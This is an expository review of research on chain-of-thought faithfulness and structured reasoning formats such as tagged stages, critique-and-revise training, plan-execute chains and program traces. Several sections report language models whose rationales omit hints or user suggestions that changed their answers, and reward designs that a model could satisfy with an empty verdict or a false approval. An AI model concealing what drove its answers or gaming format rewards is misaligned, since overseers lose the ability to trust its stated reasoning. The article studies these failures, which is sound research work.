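# Structured Reasoning Formats for Controllable and Interpretable Language Model Rationales

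## Why free-form rationales are hard to check and steer

A rationale is the text a language model writes, before or alongside an answer, to explain how it reaches that answer. Usually it is free-form, meaning ordinary prose with no required parts. A structured reasoning format requires the rationale to have parts that a person or software can identify, such as marked stages, named steps, fields to fill in, or a small program that a computer then runs. Researchers proposed these formats partly because free-form rationales, though easy to read, turned out to be weak evidence of how a model gets its answers.

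### How a model writes a rationale

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model on the result, repeating these steps until the output ends.

Chain-of-thought prompting uses this loop to get a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. The prompt either contains a few worked examples with their reasoning or just ends with "Let's think step by step". *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) recounts that this phrase alone can improve performance significantly. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues report that chain-of-thought prompting raised a model's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, from 28% to 43%.

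Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe chain-of-thought generation in two steps. The model M first draws a rationale c from M(· | x), where x is the question and the bar means "given". It then draws the answer y from M(· | x, c). The model has access to both the question and the rationale when it writes the answer, but nothing in the procedure fixes how much each one affects it, so M(y | x, c) could be about the same whatever c contains. As Lanham and colleagues point out, coming before the answer does not make the rationale its cause.

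Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning has a term for whether a model's answer depends on its rationale. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect pairs of inputs x and desired outputs y and adjust the model's parameters θ to make those outputs more probable. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes the goal as maximising the sum of log p_θ(y | x) over the pairs. If the outputs include rationales, the model learns to write similar text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own outputs, and training raises the probability of those that earn a high reward. With checkable rewards, a program assigns the reward, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known solution. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its model R1, samples a group of outputs for the same question and gives each one the score (r − m) / s,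 where r is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two outputs in eight are correct, those two get positive scores and become more probable, including any sentences in them that contributed nothing. Models that have had a lot of this reinforcement learning, and write long rationales as a result, are called reasoning models.

### Faithful, plausible, controllable, interpretable

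A model is asked how many pens Maya has left if she buys 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 8. It writes, "Three boxes hold 36 pens, and 36 minus 8 is 28."

Faithfulness is the degree to which the written rationale actually produced the answer. If the model learned the answer 28 from a near-copy of the problem in its training data and would have given it without the rationale, the sentence is unfaithful, although everything in it is true. Plausibility is how convincing a rationale looks to a reader, and here it is equally high whether or not the sentence is faithful. Controllability is the degree to which people can prescribe or edit the reasoning and have the answer change accordingly. Someone who changes 36 to 35 and lets the model finish should get 27.

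A rationale is interpretable to the degree that a person or program can tell from its text how the model reached its answer, and readable text does not guarantee this. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model many times from successive points in its own rationales and measured how often it still reached the same answer. In one geometry solution, two nearly identical sentences raised the possibility of an error. Only the second, which uncovered a sign error in the placement of a point, changed how often the model reached that answer, raising it from about 52% to 94%. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered, capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise.

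### Influences that rationales leave out

Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration of unfaithful rationales in 2023. They altered prompts for tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard reasoning problems, to push models towards a particular option, for instance by suggesting an answer or reordering the choices. The models changed their answers, and according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their rationales never mentioned the alterations that had influenced them.

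*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tests whether models' rationales describe the influence of a hint that changes their answers. In one example, a model is asked which culture was once known as the temple-mound builders, and it correctly answers Mississippian. When the prompt adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is Hohokam, the model switches. In one response, it writes that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it writes that the Hohokam culture is associated with the temple-mound builders, without mentioning the professor. The test counts only switched answers, and a second language model judges whether each rationale describes the hint's influence. DeepSeek-R1 described it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. When the hint was a user's follow-up objection ending in "Are you sure?",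 every model scored near zero.

Chua and Evans suspect that older training methods made models less likely to mention the hint in their rationales. Developers often trained non-reasoning models against a reward model, which scores the whole response, including the rationale, on how much people would like it. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a stand-in for a reward model, it gave higher scores to the responses that left out the hint. This evidence is indirect because the real reward models are not public.

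Later measurements of how often reasoning models acknowledge hints disagree widely. Using six kinds of hint in 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young tested the same six kinds on twelve open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. A hint in the prompt text changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the rationale acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, and 94.8% under a second classifier that began with keyword matching. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgment and possible changes to the model. The ranking of models also depends on the classifier,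 with Qwen3.5-27B seventh under one and first under the other. Quoting any of these percentages as a property of a model would be unwise without saying who judged acknowledgment and how.

How a hint reaches the model also affects how often the rationale discloses its influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as political leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search, and was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference. Among answers that followed the preference, the study measured how often the rationale recorded a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models recorded this less often when the evidence came through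 a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between message and tool ranged from 0.08 for GLM 5.2 to 0.77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a rationale can leave out a hint and still report real reasoning, because it compresses a very large computation into a few sentences. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test marked at least 80% of rationales as unfaithful. Yet when they replaced those rationales with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, so some of the rationales marked unfaithful did affect the answer. When they sampled 16 rationales per question, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 0.9 for one model but below 0.5 for the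 other two. Sampling more rationales hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or took the form of black squares beside the options. Their argument is a good reason not to call all these rationales fabrications, but it is less help to someone who has a single rationale to read and needs to know whether a hint decided the answer.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,834 pairs of questions of the type "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", asking each question ten times. Asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the places were swapped, it again answered no, saying that "south of" has no useful meaning between continents. The researchers counted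 a pair only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on such questions. Across 15 models, the share of pairs counted ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers acknowledge that rewording a question may instead lead a model to recall different facts, which would produce much the same pattern of answers.

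How much written reasoning matters seems to depend on the task. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) reports how often a version of the open model Tulu, trained with checkable rewards, followed a user's wrong suggestion. Reasoning before answering cut the rate from 0.90 to 0.01 on arithmetic, but only from 0.96 to 0.65 on knowledge questions. A keyword search of 109 rationales from cases where Tulu and OLMo models followed the wrong suggestion on knowledge questions found no mention of the suggestion.

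### Cutting and corrupting the text

A more direct test is to edit the rationale, keep the question fixed, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each rationale after every sentence and asked for an answer each time. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. In a second experiment, another model wrote a mistake into one sentence, and the first model continued from there. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order. On most tasks, larger models relied less on what they had written, probably because they could answer without it.

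Mehta applied the crudest version of the test to newer models, asking each to answer 100 grade-school maths problems with and without written reasoning. The answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2, 44% for DeepSeek-v3.2, 27% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26% for Gemini 3 Flash. Where the answers agreed, the model evidently didn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer, but it may still have used that reasoning when it was there.

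Question difficulty explains part of the variation. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, interrupted DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B at different points in their rationales and forced an answer. They also asked a separate model whether the text up to that point had indicated an answer. On broad exam questions that mostly need recall, the forced answer matched the final one early on, well before the text indicated it. On graduate-level science questions, the two measures rose more closely together, most clearly for DeepSeek-R1.

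Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, kept only problems on which the reasoning clearly helped, and still found that much of the text had little effect on the answer. Typically, the model went from no settled answer to its final one in a single sentence. That sentence came 13% to 23% of the way through the rationale for one Gemma model, and 43% to 68% of the way through for gpt-oss-20b. The text after it often read like doubt and rechecking, but the answer did not change. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers before that sentence in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered a fifth of the numbers after it.

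The most telling results on steering a model by editing its reasoning come from Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They corrupted one step in rationales that had led to correct answers, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B on grade-school maths, only 3.9% of the corruptions led to a wrong answer. In 94.5% of cases the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error, though how many recoveries count as silent depends heavily on the instructions to the judge. On BIG-Bench Hard, 40.9% of corruptions led to a wrong answer. Recovering from planted mistakes helps accuracy, but it also means that a deliberate edit may do nothing on an easy problem and take full effect on a hard one, and nothing in the text indicates which to expect. Other researchers have since made the same kind of edit to the checklists and queries that models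 write before a decision.

### One problem in four forms

One response is to keep free text and train for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes training that aims to strengthen the rationale's causal role, or that rewards rationales from which an observer can predict what the model will do. Cohen and Cohen (2024), in *Watch Your Steps*, attribute a significant part of the difficulty to the form of the text. A chain-of-thought explanation "can take nearly any form", so no general program can find its steps, identify what each one used, or compare many explanations. A program can do all of this with symbolic proofs, whose steps have known types and combine by known rules. Cohen and Cohen's remedy, Program Trace Prompting, has the model write its reasoning as a series of named steps.

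Maya's pens show what changes as the form gets stricter. In free text, the model may write anything:

```
Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pens, so she has 36.
She gives away 8, which leaves 28.
```

With tagged stages, each segment carries a label for its function, and the prose inside remains free:

```
[plan]    Find the total, then subtract the pens given away. [/plan]
[solve]   3 x 12 = 36, and 36 - 8 = 28. [/solve]
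[verify]  28 + 8 = 36, which is 3 boxes of 12. [/verify]
[answer]  28 [/answer]
```

A program can now check that a verification stage exists. It cannot tell whether the verification had any effect, and the experiments on late rechecking give reason for doubt. Named steps with inputs and outputs go further:

```
total_pens(boxes=3, pens_per_box=12)  ->  36
pens_left(total=36, given_away=8)     ->  28
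```

Here a program can confirm that the second step takes in the 36 that the first one put out, and can redo either step separately. The model still writes every number itself, though, by the same token-by-token process as before, and could put 28 at the end whatever stood above it. An executable graph takes that last part away from the model:

```
n1 = multiply(3, 12)
n2 = subtract(n1, 8)
return n2
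```

Each line is a node, and the second line links to the first by mentioning n1. An executor, a deterministic program, computes 36 and 28 from the graph instead of the model writing them, so changing the 8 to a 9 will always give 27. This guarantees that the answer follows from the graph, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that graph. A hint in the prompt could still have led the model to write add where it should have written subtract.

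## Dividing the rationale into tagged stages

Tagged stages, which put labels around passages of ordinary text, are the loosest structured form. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a minimal version. To train R1-Zero, the model's precursor, DeepSeek added two equally weighted rewards, an accuracy reward for a correct final answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside a pair of thinking tags. DeepSeek used fixed rules for both and avoided scoring the reasoning with another neural network, because models learn to exploit such scorers. The tags separated the rationale from the answer but left the rationale free-form.

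More recent formats also divide the rationale itself into tagged stages. The main aims are to save tokens and to train each skill, such as checking, separately. A single reward for the final answer does not allow separate training.

### An answer, a critique and a revision

In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) first measured how much reasoning models gain from checking their own work. They collected rationales from four models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and used GPT-4.1 to label the operations in each one. Checking and revising were far more common than planning, drawing inferences or reframing the problem. When they compared answers before and after revision, they found that over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was correct. This fits Scalena and colleagues' finding that late rechecking rarely changes an answer,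 although a model cannot predict which checks will be unnecessary.

Their format, SCR, has three stages. The answer stage holds a complete first solution. The critic stage assesses it and ends with T if the solution is correct or F if it is not. After a T the model stops, and after an F it writes a revised solution. In one training example, 2,015 numbered people stand in a line, only neighbours can swap places, and the problem asks how many swaps it takes for persons 100 and 1000 to change places. In outline, the rationale runs:

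```
[answer]   They are 900 places apart, so 900 swaps. [/answer]
[critic]   This moves only one of the two people. F [/critic]
[revised]  900 swaps move person 100 up the line, and 899 more
           bring person 1000 back: 1799. [/revised]
```

Han and colleagues write the probability of such a rationale as a product. With one round of correction it is

p(y | x) = p(y₀ | x) · p(c₀ | x, y₀) · p(y₁ | x, y₀, c₀)

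where x is the problem, y₀ the first answer, c₀ the critique and y₁ the revision. Each further round adds another critique and another revision. The factors correspond to three skills that training can target: solving a problem, judging a solution and repairing it. The formula does not make the revision depend on the critique, however. By the chain rule of probability, any text in three parts has a probability of this form, even if the third part ignores the second.

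### Training each stage

To build training data, the researchers sampled solutions from several models and sorted them into right and wrong. Teacher models then wrote critiques, and the researchers kept only the critiques that judged the solution correctly. For wrong solutions, the teachers also wrote revisions, trying a small repair before a fresh solution, and the researchers kept the revisions that reached the right answer.

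The supervised phase teaches the model when to stop. If a critique confirms the first answer, the training text ends there with an end-of-text marker. If the critique finds an error, the text has no marker at that point and continues into the revision. Wrong first answers pose a problem, because the model needs to see them to learn to criticise them but should not learn to write them. Han and colleagues handle this by masking the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

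L = −Σ mₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)

Here yₜ is the token at position t and y₍<t₎ is everything before it. The mask mₜ is 0 for tokens in a wrong first answer and 1 for all others, so the wrong answer serves only as context. In tests on Qwen2.5-3B, removing either device lowered accuracy. Without the stopping rule, the model often stopped too early on hard problems.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO follows. Its format reward checks five conditions, each worth 1 if the output meets it and 0 otherwise:

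1. The output has both an answer stage and a critic stage.
2. The critic stage ends in T or F.
3. A revised stage follows any F.
4. The final result in each solution is in a box, which a program can find.
5. The tags are in the right order.

The reward is the product of the five values, so a single violation reduces it to zero. All five conditions concern form, so a critic stage containing only the letter T would pass.

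The first reinforcement phase trains only the answer and critic stages. An output earns 0.1 for correct format, 1 for a correct first answer and 1 for a correct verdict on that answer. The second phase trains the whole rationale and rewards a correct final answer instead of a correct verdict. It also penalizes revisions, deducting 0.1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.3 for trying to correct one and failing, and 0.5 for revising an answer that was already right, even if the answer stays right. Making no revision carries no penalty.

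On the hardest problems, the second-phase rewards favour a false T. Suppose the first answer is wrong and the model has a probability q of repairing it. If it writes F and tries to repair the answer, its reward is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 when it succeeds and −0.3 when it fails, an average of 0.9q − 0.3(1 − q). If it writes T and stops, its reward is 0. Trying therefore has the higher average reward only when q is above one quarter. It is unclear whether the trained models drift towards false Ts, because Han and colleagues report verdict accuracy only up to the end of the first phase.

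### What SCR gains

The researchers trained three models and averaged their accuracy over five maths benchmarks and three covering science and other subjects. The strongest comparison is with ordinary fine-tuning on long free-form rationales followed by GRPO, which used the same number of fine-tuning examples and the same reinforcement learning problems.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
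|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43.55 | 34.05 | 24.71 |
| GRPO alone | 46.60 | 39.03 | 31.63 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then GRPO | 46.72 | 38.98 | 33.43 |
| SCR, supervised phase only | 39.16 | 26.53 | 29.22 |
| SCR, first reinforcement phase | 43.92 | 34.72 | 33.45 |
| SCR, complete | 48.03 | 39.75 | 34.25 |

The complete method has the highest average on every model, but it beats the best alternative by only 0.7 to 1.3 points, and the results have no error margins. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher with ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO (15.33) than with the complete method (13.67).

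Supervised training on the format initially lowered both Qwen models' scores well below their starting points. The 3B model's score on ARC, a set of science questions, fell from 69.20 to 29.69. Reinforcement learning then raised the models' scores above where they had started. Prompting a model to criticise and revise its work was no substitute for training, and lowered Llama3.1-8B's average from 24.71 to 8.64.

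SCR also shortens the output, because the model stops as soon as it approves its first answer. On MATH500, outputs were nearly 50% shorter than those of common baselines, though Han and colleagues measured length only on Qwen2.5-3B.

The largest improvement is in the verdicts. Averaged over the maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B judged its own answers correctly 56.31% of the time before training, 71.72% after the supervised phase and 87.06% after the first reinforcement phase. The untrained model was overconfident. It accepted 93% of its right answers, but only 41% of the answers it accepted were right. After training, both figures were about 75%.

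On hard problems, though, verdict accuracy can overstate how well a model judges its answers. After the first reinforcement phase, Llama3.1-8B solved about 4% of the 2024 AIME problems, so a critic stage that always ended in F would have been right about 96% of the time. The model's verdicts were right 94.33% of the time. The MATH500 results are more convincing, because Qwen2.5-7B gave the right answer 77% of the time and 87% of its verdicts were correct, whereas approving every answer would have been right only 77% of the time.

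Training the model to give verdicts also competes with training it to answer. When the researchers halved the weight of the verdict reward for Qwen2.5-3B, its average maths score after the first reinforcement phase rose from 25.95 to 27.73.

### A plan and its execution

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore-Execute Chain*, use two stages: a short numbered plan π and a detailed execution e that carries it out. For a question c, they write

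p(π, e | c) = p(π | c) · p(e | π, c)

As with SCR, the formula alone does not make the second part depend on the first. Yang and colleagues tried to create that dependence through the training data. They summarised a finished solution as a plan, then had the model write a new solution that followed the plan. If they had kept the original solution, it would not have depended on the plan, and a model trained on such examples could have learned to write its usual solution whatever the plan contained.

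A language model scored how closely executions followed their plans, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.499 with the simple method and 0.998 with the extra step. Yang and colleagues also report a score for executions that answer without the plan, which rose from 0.864 to 1.000. If those executions had no access to the plan, an execution can score near 1 without the plan affecting it, and the first result is weaker evidence that plans guide executions than it seems.

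During reinforcement learning, a further reward compares the titles of the steps in the plan, S₁, with the titles in the execution, S₂:

r = 0.1 · (|S₁ ∩ S₂| / max(|S₁|, |S₂|) − 1)

The reward is 0 if all the titles match and −0.025 if three out of four do. In one example, two cyclists 45 miles apart ride towards each other. The third step of the plan is to divide the distance by their combined speed, and the execution repeats that title above the calculation 45 / 30 = 1.5 hours. The program that assigns the reward checks only for the titles, so this reward would have been the same if the calculation had multiplied the two numbers instead.

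Averaged over seven maths benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached 61.5% with the full method and 60.0% with GRPO alone, and its outputs were slightly longer. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 58.4% and 56.5%. The special reinforcement phase was necessary for this gain. When the researchers taught Qwen3-8B the format and then used ordinary GRPO, it scored 57.7%, lower than without the format.

The main saving in tokens comes from generating many plans and executing few, since a plan takes at most 512 tokens, much less than a full solution. In one procedure, the model wrote 32 plans, chose one, executed it, and revised the plan if the execution broke down. It solved 53.3% of the 2024 AIME problems using 12,400 tokens per question, while a majority vote over 32 full solutions reached 50.0% with 86,200 tokens. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the difference in accuracy is a single problem, but the procedure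 used about a seventh of the tokens. Other results were erratic. When the model picked the best plan and executed it once, accuracy was 43.3% with four plans to choose from and 26.7% with eight. Yang and colleagues report that an experimental error made these results wrong in an earlier version of the paper, and that they have rechecked them.

Separating the plan also lets developers retrain only the planning. For medical questions, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on medical plans, mixed with a little of the original training data. This used 10 million medical tokens, compared with 286 million for ordinary fine-tuning. The average score was 77.1, compared with 73.1 for ordinary fine-tuning. The unmodified model scored 76.8, so the main benefit was avoiding the drop in score that ordinary fine-tuning caused.

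Yang and colleagues list as a limitation that the model carries out a bad plan in full instead of correcting it along the way. This would be an advantage for someone who wants to steer the model by editing the plan, since Jia and Mu's edits to free-form rationales often had no effect. However, the evidence that this format behaves differently is the adherence score, which comes from comparing plans with their executions and doesn't test whether editing a plan changes what the model does.

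### Tagging individual steps

Dong and Fan (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Models through Structured Reasoning*, use much finer divisions. They prompt the model to start each sentence with one of 23 tags, including "assumption", "decompose", "verify" and "summarize". They chose the tags by discarding the ones DeepSeek-R1 rarely used, then fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 tagged solutions. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 itself to use the tags cut its average output on MATH500 from 2,945 tokens to 1,577, while accuracy stayed at about 93%. On another set of competition problems, however, the tags made its output 20% longer.

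The tags also mark where one step ends and the next begins, so a program can treat the rationale as a graph. Dong and Fan build the graph from attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes when the model processes the current one. Each step is a node, and the attention between two steps sets the capacity of the link between them. The program discards weak links, then calculates F, the maximum flow from the question to the answer, as if the links were pipes. It removes each step k in turn, records the drop in flow, ΔFₖ, and counts the step as important if the drop is large.

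The MaxFlow reward favours rationales in which importance is spread evenly:

Q = 1 − (sum of ΔFₖ over the most important quarter of steps) / (sum of ΔFₖ over all steps)

If removing four steps one at a time reduces the flow by 4, 2, 1 and 1, then Q is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. If each removal reduces it by 2, Q is 0.75. It is less obvious why balanced reasoning should be better. Scalena and colleagues found that models typically settle on an answer in a single sentence, and a correct solution may well depend on one insight. Attention is also only a proxy for influence, since a step can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer.

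A second reward compares the sequence of tags in each rationale with the sequences in other attempts at the same question. A correct rationale earns more for resembling other correct ones and less for resembling incorrect ones. The comparison uses the tags and the lengths of the steps, but not the meaning of the text.

The gains were small. After 150 training steps, the model trained with the MaxFlow reward averaged 58.1% on the three larger maths benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for an ordinary accuracy reward. Each figure has a margin of about two points. The tag-sequence reward reduced the average length from 1,873 tokens to 1,504, while accuracy fell from 56.7% to 56.0%. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2025) extended the work to a 7-billion-parameter model in *Structured Reasoning for LLMs*. They report that both rewards beat ordinary GRPO and that accuracy hardly varied when they changed how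 randomly the model picked its tokens.

### Whether a tag describes its contents

The case for interpretability is much weaker than the case for efficiency. Yang and colleagues state that visible plans make a model's reasoning more transparent and easier to audit. They support this with an analogy to a psychological theory in which people commit to a plan before acting on it, but they do not test whether reading the plans helps people understand the model.

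Dong and colleagues' experiment on explainability begins in the earlier paper, where Dong and Fan inserted irrelevant steps into 70 correct rationales, such as remarks about being distracted or steps from other problems. They then tested which methods could identify the inserted steps. Methods based on attention between steps did better than random removal and, overall, better than perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is under the model. This is evidence that attention scores can identify useless steps, but it doesn't show whether sentences tagged "verify" actually check the reasoning.

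SCR's T and F verdicts are easier to test because a program can check whether each is right about the answer. However, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from validity, which is whether the written reasoning is sound. A correct verdict is some evidence of validity, but it does not show that the preceding explanation led to the verdict or that the revision used that explanation. The reward in the first reinforcement phase depends only on the T or F.

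None of these three projects directly tests whether the tags fit the text inside them, and stricter format rules do not ensure that they do. *Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026), for instance, rewards links that suit their labels. A step labelled "refine" must build on exactly one earlier step, but a model could satisfy that rule without refining anything. Semi-structured reasoning models give a checker more information by naming each step and writing out its inputs and outputs.

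Two other projects come closer by testing whether the contents of a stage matter. Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, divide rationales into "try" blocks for scratch work and "outcome" blocks for the conclusion of each step. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on this format gave an average score of 73.6 on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 71.0 for the same solutions without the blocks. When the researchers replaced every word in the outcome blocks of the training data with a meaningless filler token and trained the model again, it scored 72.2. Nearly half the gain therefore remained when the conclusions had no content, although the exact proportion is uncertain because the comparison uses single training runs.

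In a second test, they trained the model to work without its earlier scratch work and deleted each try block once the outcome was complete. The average fell from 73.6 to 67.2, a relative drop of 8.76%. This loss is modest given that the outcome blocks are only about 15% as long as the try blocks, which suggests that the short conclusions contain most of what the model needs. However, the model computes its internal representation of each outcome while the scratch work is still visible and keeps that representation in memory after the deletion, so it may also be using information that the written conclusion leaves out.

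*Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding* (2026) examines the reasoning stages of a model that scores videos against a written prompt. The model plans by listing the prompt's requirements, then checks each one and gives a score. It produced error-free plans 79.0% of the time, and the other plans omitted or altered something in the prompt. In 29.2% of cases, the checks and the scoring rules were not enough to reproduce the final score. The model also tags each requirement as critical or minor, but giving them all the same tag reduced accuracy only modestly. The paper still interprets these tags as a sign of which requirements the model treats as central, a claim that needs better evidence given the small drop in accuracy.

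## Naming each step and auditing the trace

A tag describes a passage's purpose but doesn't constrain the text inside it. In Program Trace Prompting, which Cohen and Cohen introduced in 2024, the model writes a trace resembling a computer program's log, in which each step has a name, inputs and an output. Software can pick out every step, have the model redo a single step in isolation, and look for steps that are missing or out of place. Semi-structured reasoning models, which followed in 2025, are trained to write such traces, and their developers used the format to build automatic checks, called audits.

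### A program with its code removed

In one BIG-Bench Hard task, the model judges whether a sentence about sport is plausible. "Santi Cazorla scored a touchdown" is implausible because Cazorla plays soccer. For each task, Cohen and Cohen wrote a small Python program, called a mock, that follows the reasoning in an existing chain-of-thought prompt. A mock only has to work on the few examples in that prompt, so the sports mock's function for naming a player's sport looks up the answer in a short list of the players and actions in those examples.

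When the mock runs, it prints a trace. In shortened notation, the trace for the Cazorla sentence is:

```
analyze_sentence(sentence)        ->  'Santi Cazorla', 'scored a touchdown.'
sport_for('Santi Cazorla')        ->  'soccer'
sport_for('scored a touchdown.')  ->  'American football and rugby'
consistent_sports('soccer', 'American football and rugby')  ->  False
answer: no
```

The next stage removes the code from every function, leaving a stub with the function's name, the types of its inputs and output, and a short description. The prompt contains these stubs, the printed traces, a new sentence, and an instruction to predict what the incomplete program would print. No complete program exists, since a general version of `sport_for` would need information about every athlete. The model supplies that information as it writes the trace token by token, and none of the steps are run as code.

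Writing a mock involves some judgement, such as whether `sport_for` should return one sport or a list. To avoid fitting these choices to the test questions, Cohen and Cohen designed the mocks using 30 questions per task, set aside another 30 for analysing errors, and kept the rest, usually 190, for the final test.

### What the format costs

Using Anthropic's Sonnet 3 model, Cohen and Cohen measured an average accuracy of 86.4% over the 23 tasks, compared with 85.5% for chain-of-thought prompting. Five tasks had statistically significant differences:

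| Task | Program traces | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Putting adjectives in order (Hyperbaton) | 97.9 | 85.8 |
| Closing brackets (Dyck Languages) | 76.2 | 62.7 |
| Multistep Arithmetic | 87.9 | 73.7 |
| Ordering objects from clues (Logical Deduction) | 87.9 | 96.3 |
| Naming shapes from drawing commands (Geometric Shapes) | 40.0 | 53.3 |

The averages exclude questions on which either prompt failed to produce a usable output, which were at most 15% of any task. Some outputs failed because they were too long, which happened more often with program traces, so the comparison slightly favors program traces.

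The loss on Geometric Shapes may have little to do with this particular prompt, because models seem to do worse on some problems when someone divides them into steps in advance. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems*, Kumar, Lei and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.1 carry out the steps of various tasks in separate calls, following a fixed sequence they had written. This gave an average score of 0.64 over 19 tasks, compared with 0.47 for a single simple prompt. On Geometric Shapes, however, it scored 0.30, compared with 0.53 for the single prompt.

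Less capable models also performed poorly with the format. On a subset of six tasks, all five open models that Cohen and Cohen tested did worse with program traces than with chain-of-thought. The most accurate of the five lost 2.8 points, and the other four lost between 9 and 13. Most of the strong proprietary models scored within about four points of their chain-of-thought results, but one fell from 92.6% to 68.0%.

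Sonnet 3 almost always followed the format. It never invented a function name, and 99.3% of its calls were well formed, meaning each had a matching output in the right place. The inputs and outputs were valid Python 98.6% of the time, and most of the exceptions were due to stray quotation marks.

This regularity saves a good deal of work because software can read the step names directly from a program trace. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) studies sequences of reasoning steps in free-form rationales, where nothing marks the steps. Its method cuts the text at paragraph breaks and at phrases such as "Wait" or "Going back", then classifies each passage as planning, computing, backtracking or one of six other types. The researchers developed these types using several language models as judges, and revised them until the judges agreed on 86% of a held-out set of passages. The names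 in a program trace are easier to read, but the model wrote them, and it could have produced a line that begins with `sport_for` by doing something other than working out a sport.

### Running one step alone

Because each step has a name and inputs, researchers can use the same prompt to request a single step. Cohen and Cohen replaced the sentence at the end of the prompt with a call such as `sport_for('scored a touchdown')`. The model often continued with the steps that usually follow, so they added examples of that step to its stub and kept only the first output with the right name.

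An ordinary Python function could compute the correct output for 16 steps on the more mechanical tasks, such as swapping two objects. The model got these steps right 91.0% of the time when it ran them alone and 97.5% of the time inside a full trace. Ten of the 16 were less accurate alone, and none was more accurate. The model can evidently perform the steps it names. It may do worse on steps run alone because the single-step prompt is less familiar, or because in a full trace it draws on text other than the inputs it lists.

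Cohen and Cohen call a step modular if its output depends only on its declared inputs. Write fᵢ for the name of step i, xᵢ for its inputs and yᵢ for its output. The step is modular if

p(yᵢ | fᵢ, xᵢ) = p(yᵢ | f₁…fᵢ, x₁…xᵢ, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of an output when the model has only the step's name and inputs, and the right side is the probability when it also has everything it wrote earlier. If the two are equal for every possible output, the earlier text affects the output only through the inputs.

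Ordinary Python functions have this property automatically, but the steps in a trace may not. Cohen and Cohen showed this by removing the first input of `consistent_sports`, which left the step with only one sport to compare. The model still answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 97.4% for the intact version, because the missing sport was in the text a few lines above. The inputs listed in the trace therefore did not include everything the model was using.

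They then forced the broken step to be modular. They ran it alone, put its output into the trace, deleted everything after it and had the model write the rest. The forced output matched the original only 56.8% of the time, yet accuracy was 97.4%. The model had often added a second `consistent_sports` call, with the earlier text available, and used its result. Jia and Mu found similar recoveries in free-form rationales, usually without mention of the error. Here the recovery was visible in the average trace length, which grew from 4.30 steps to 4.65.

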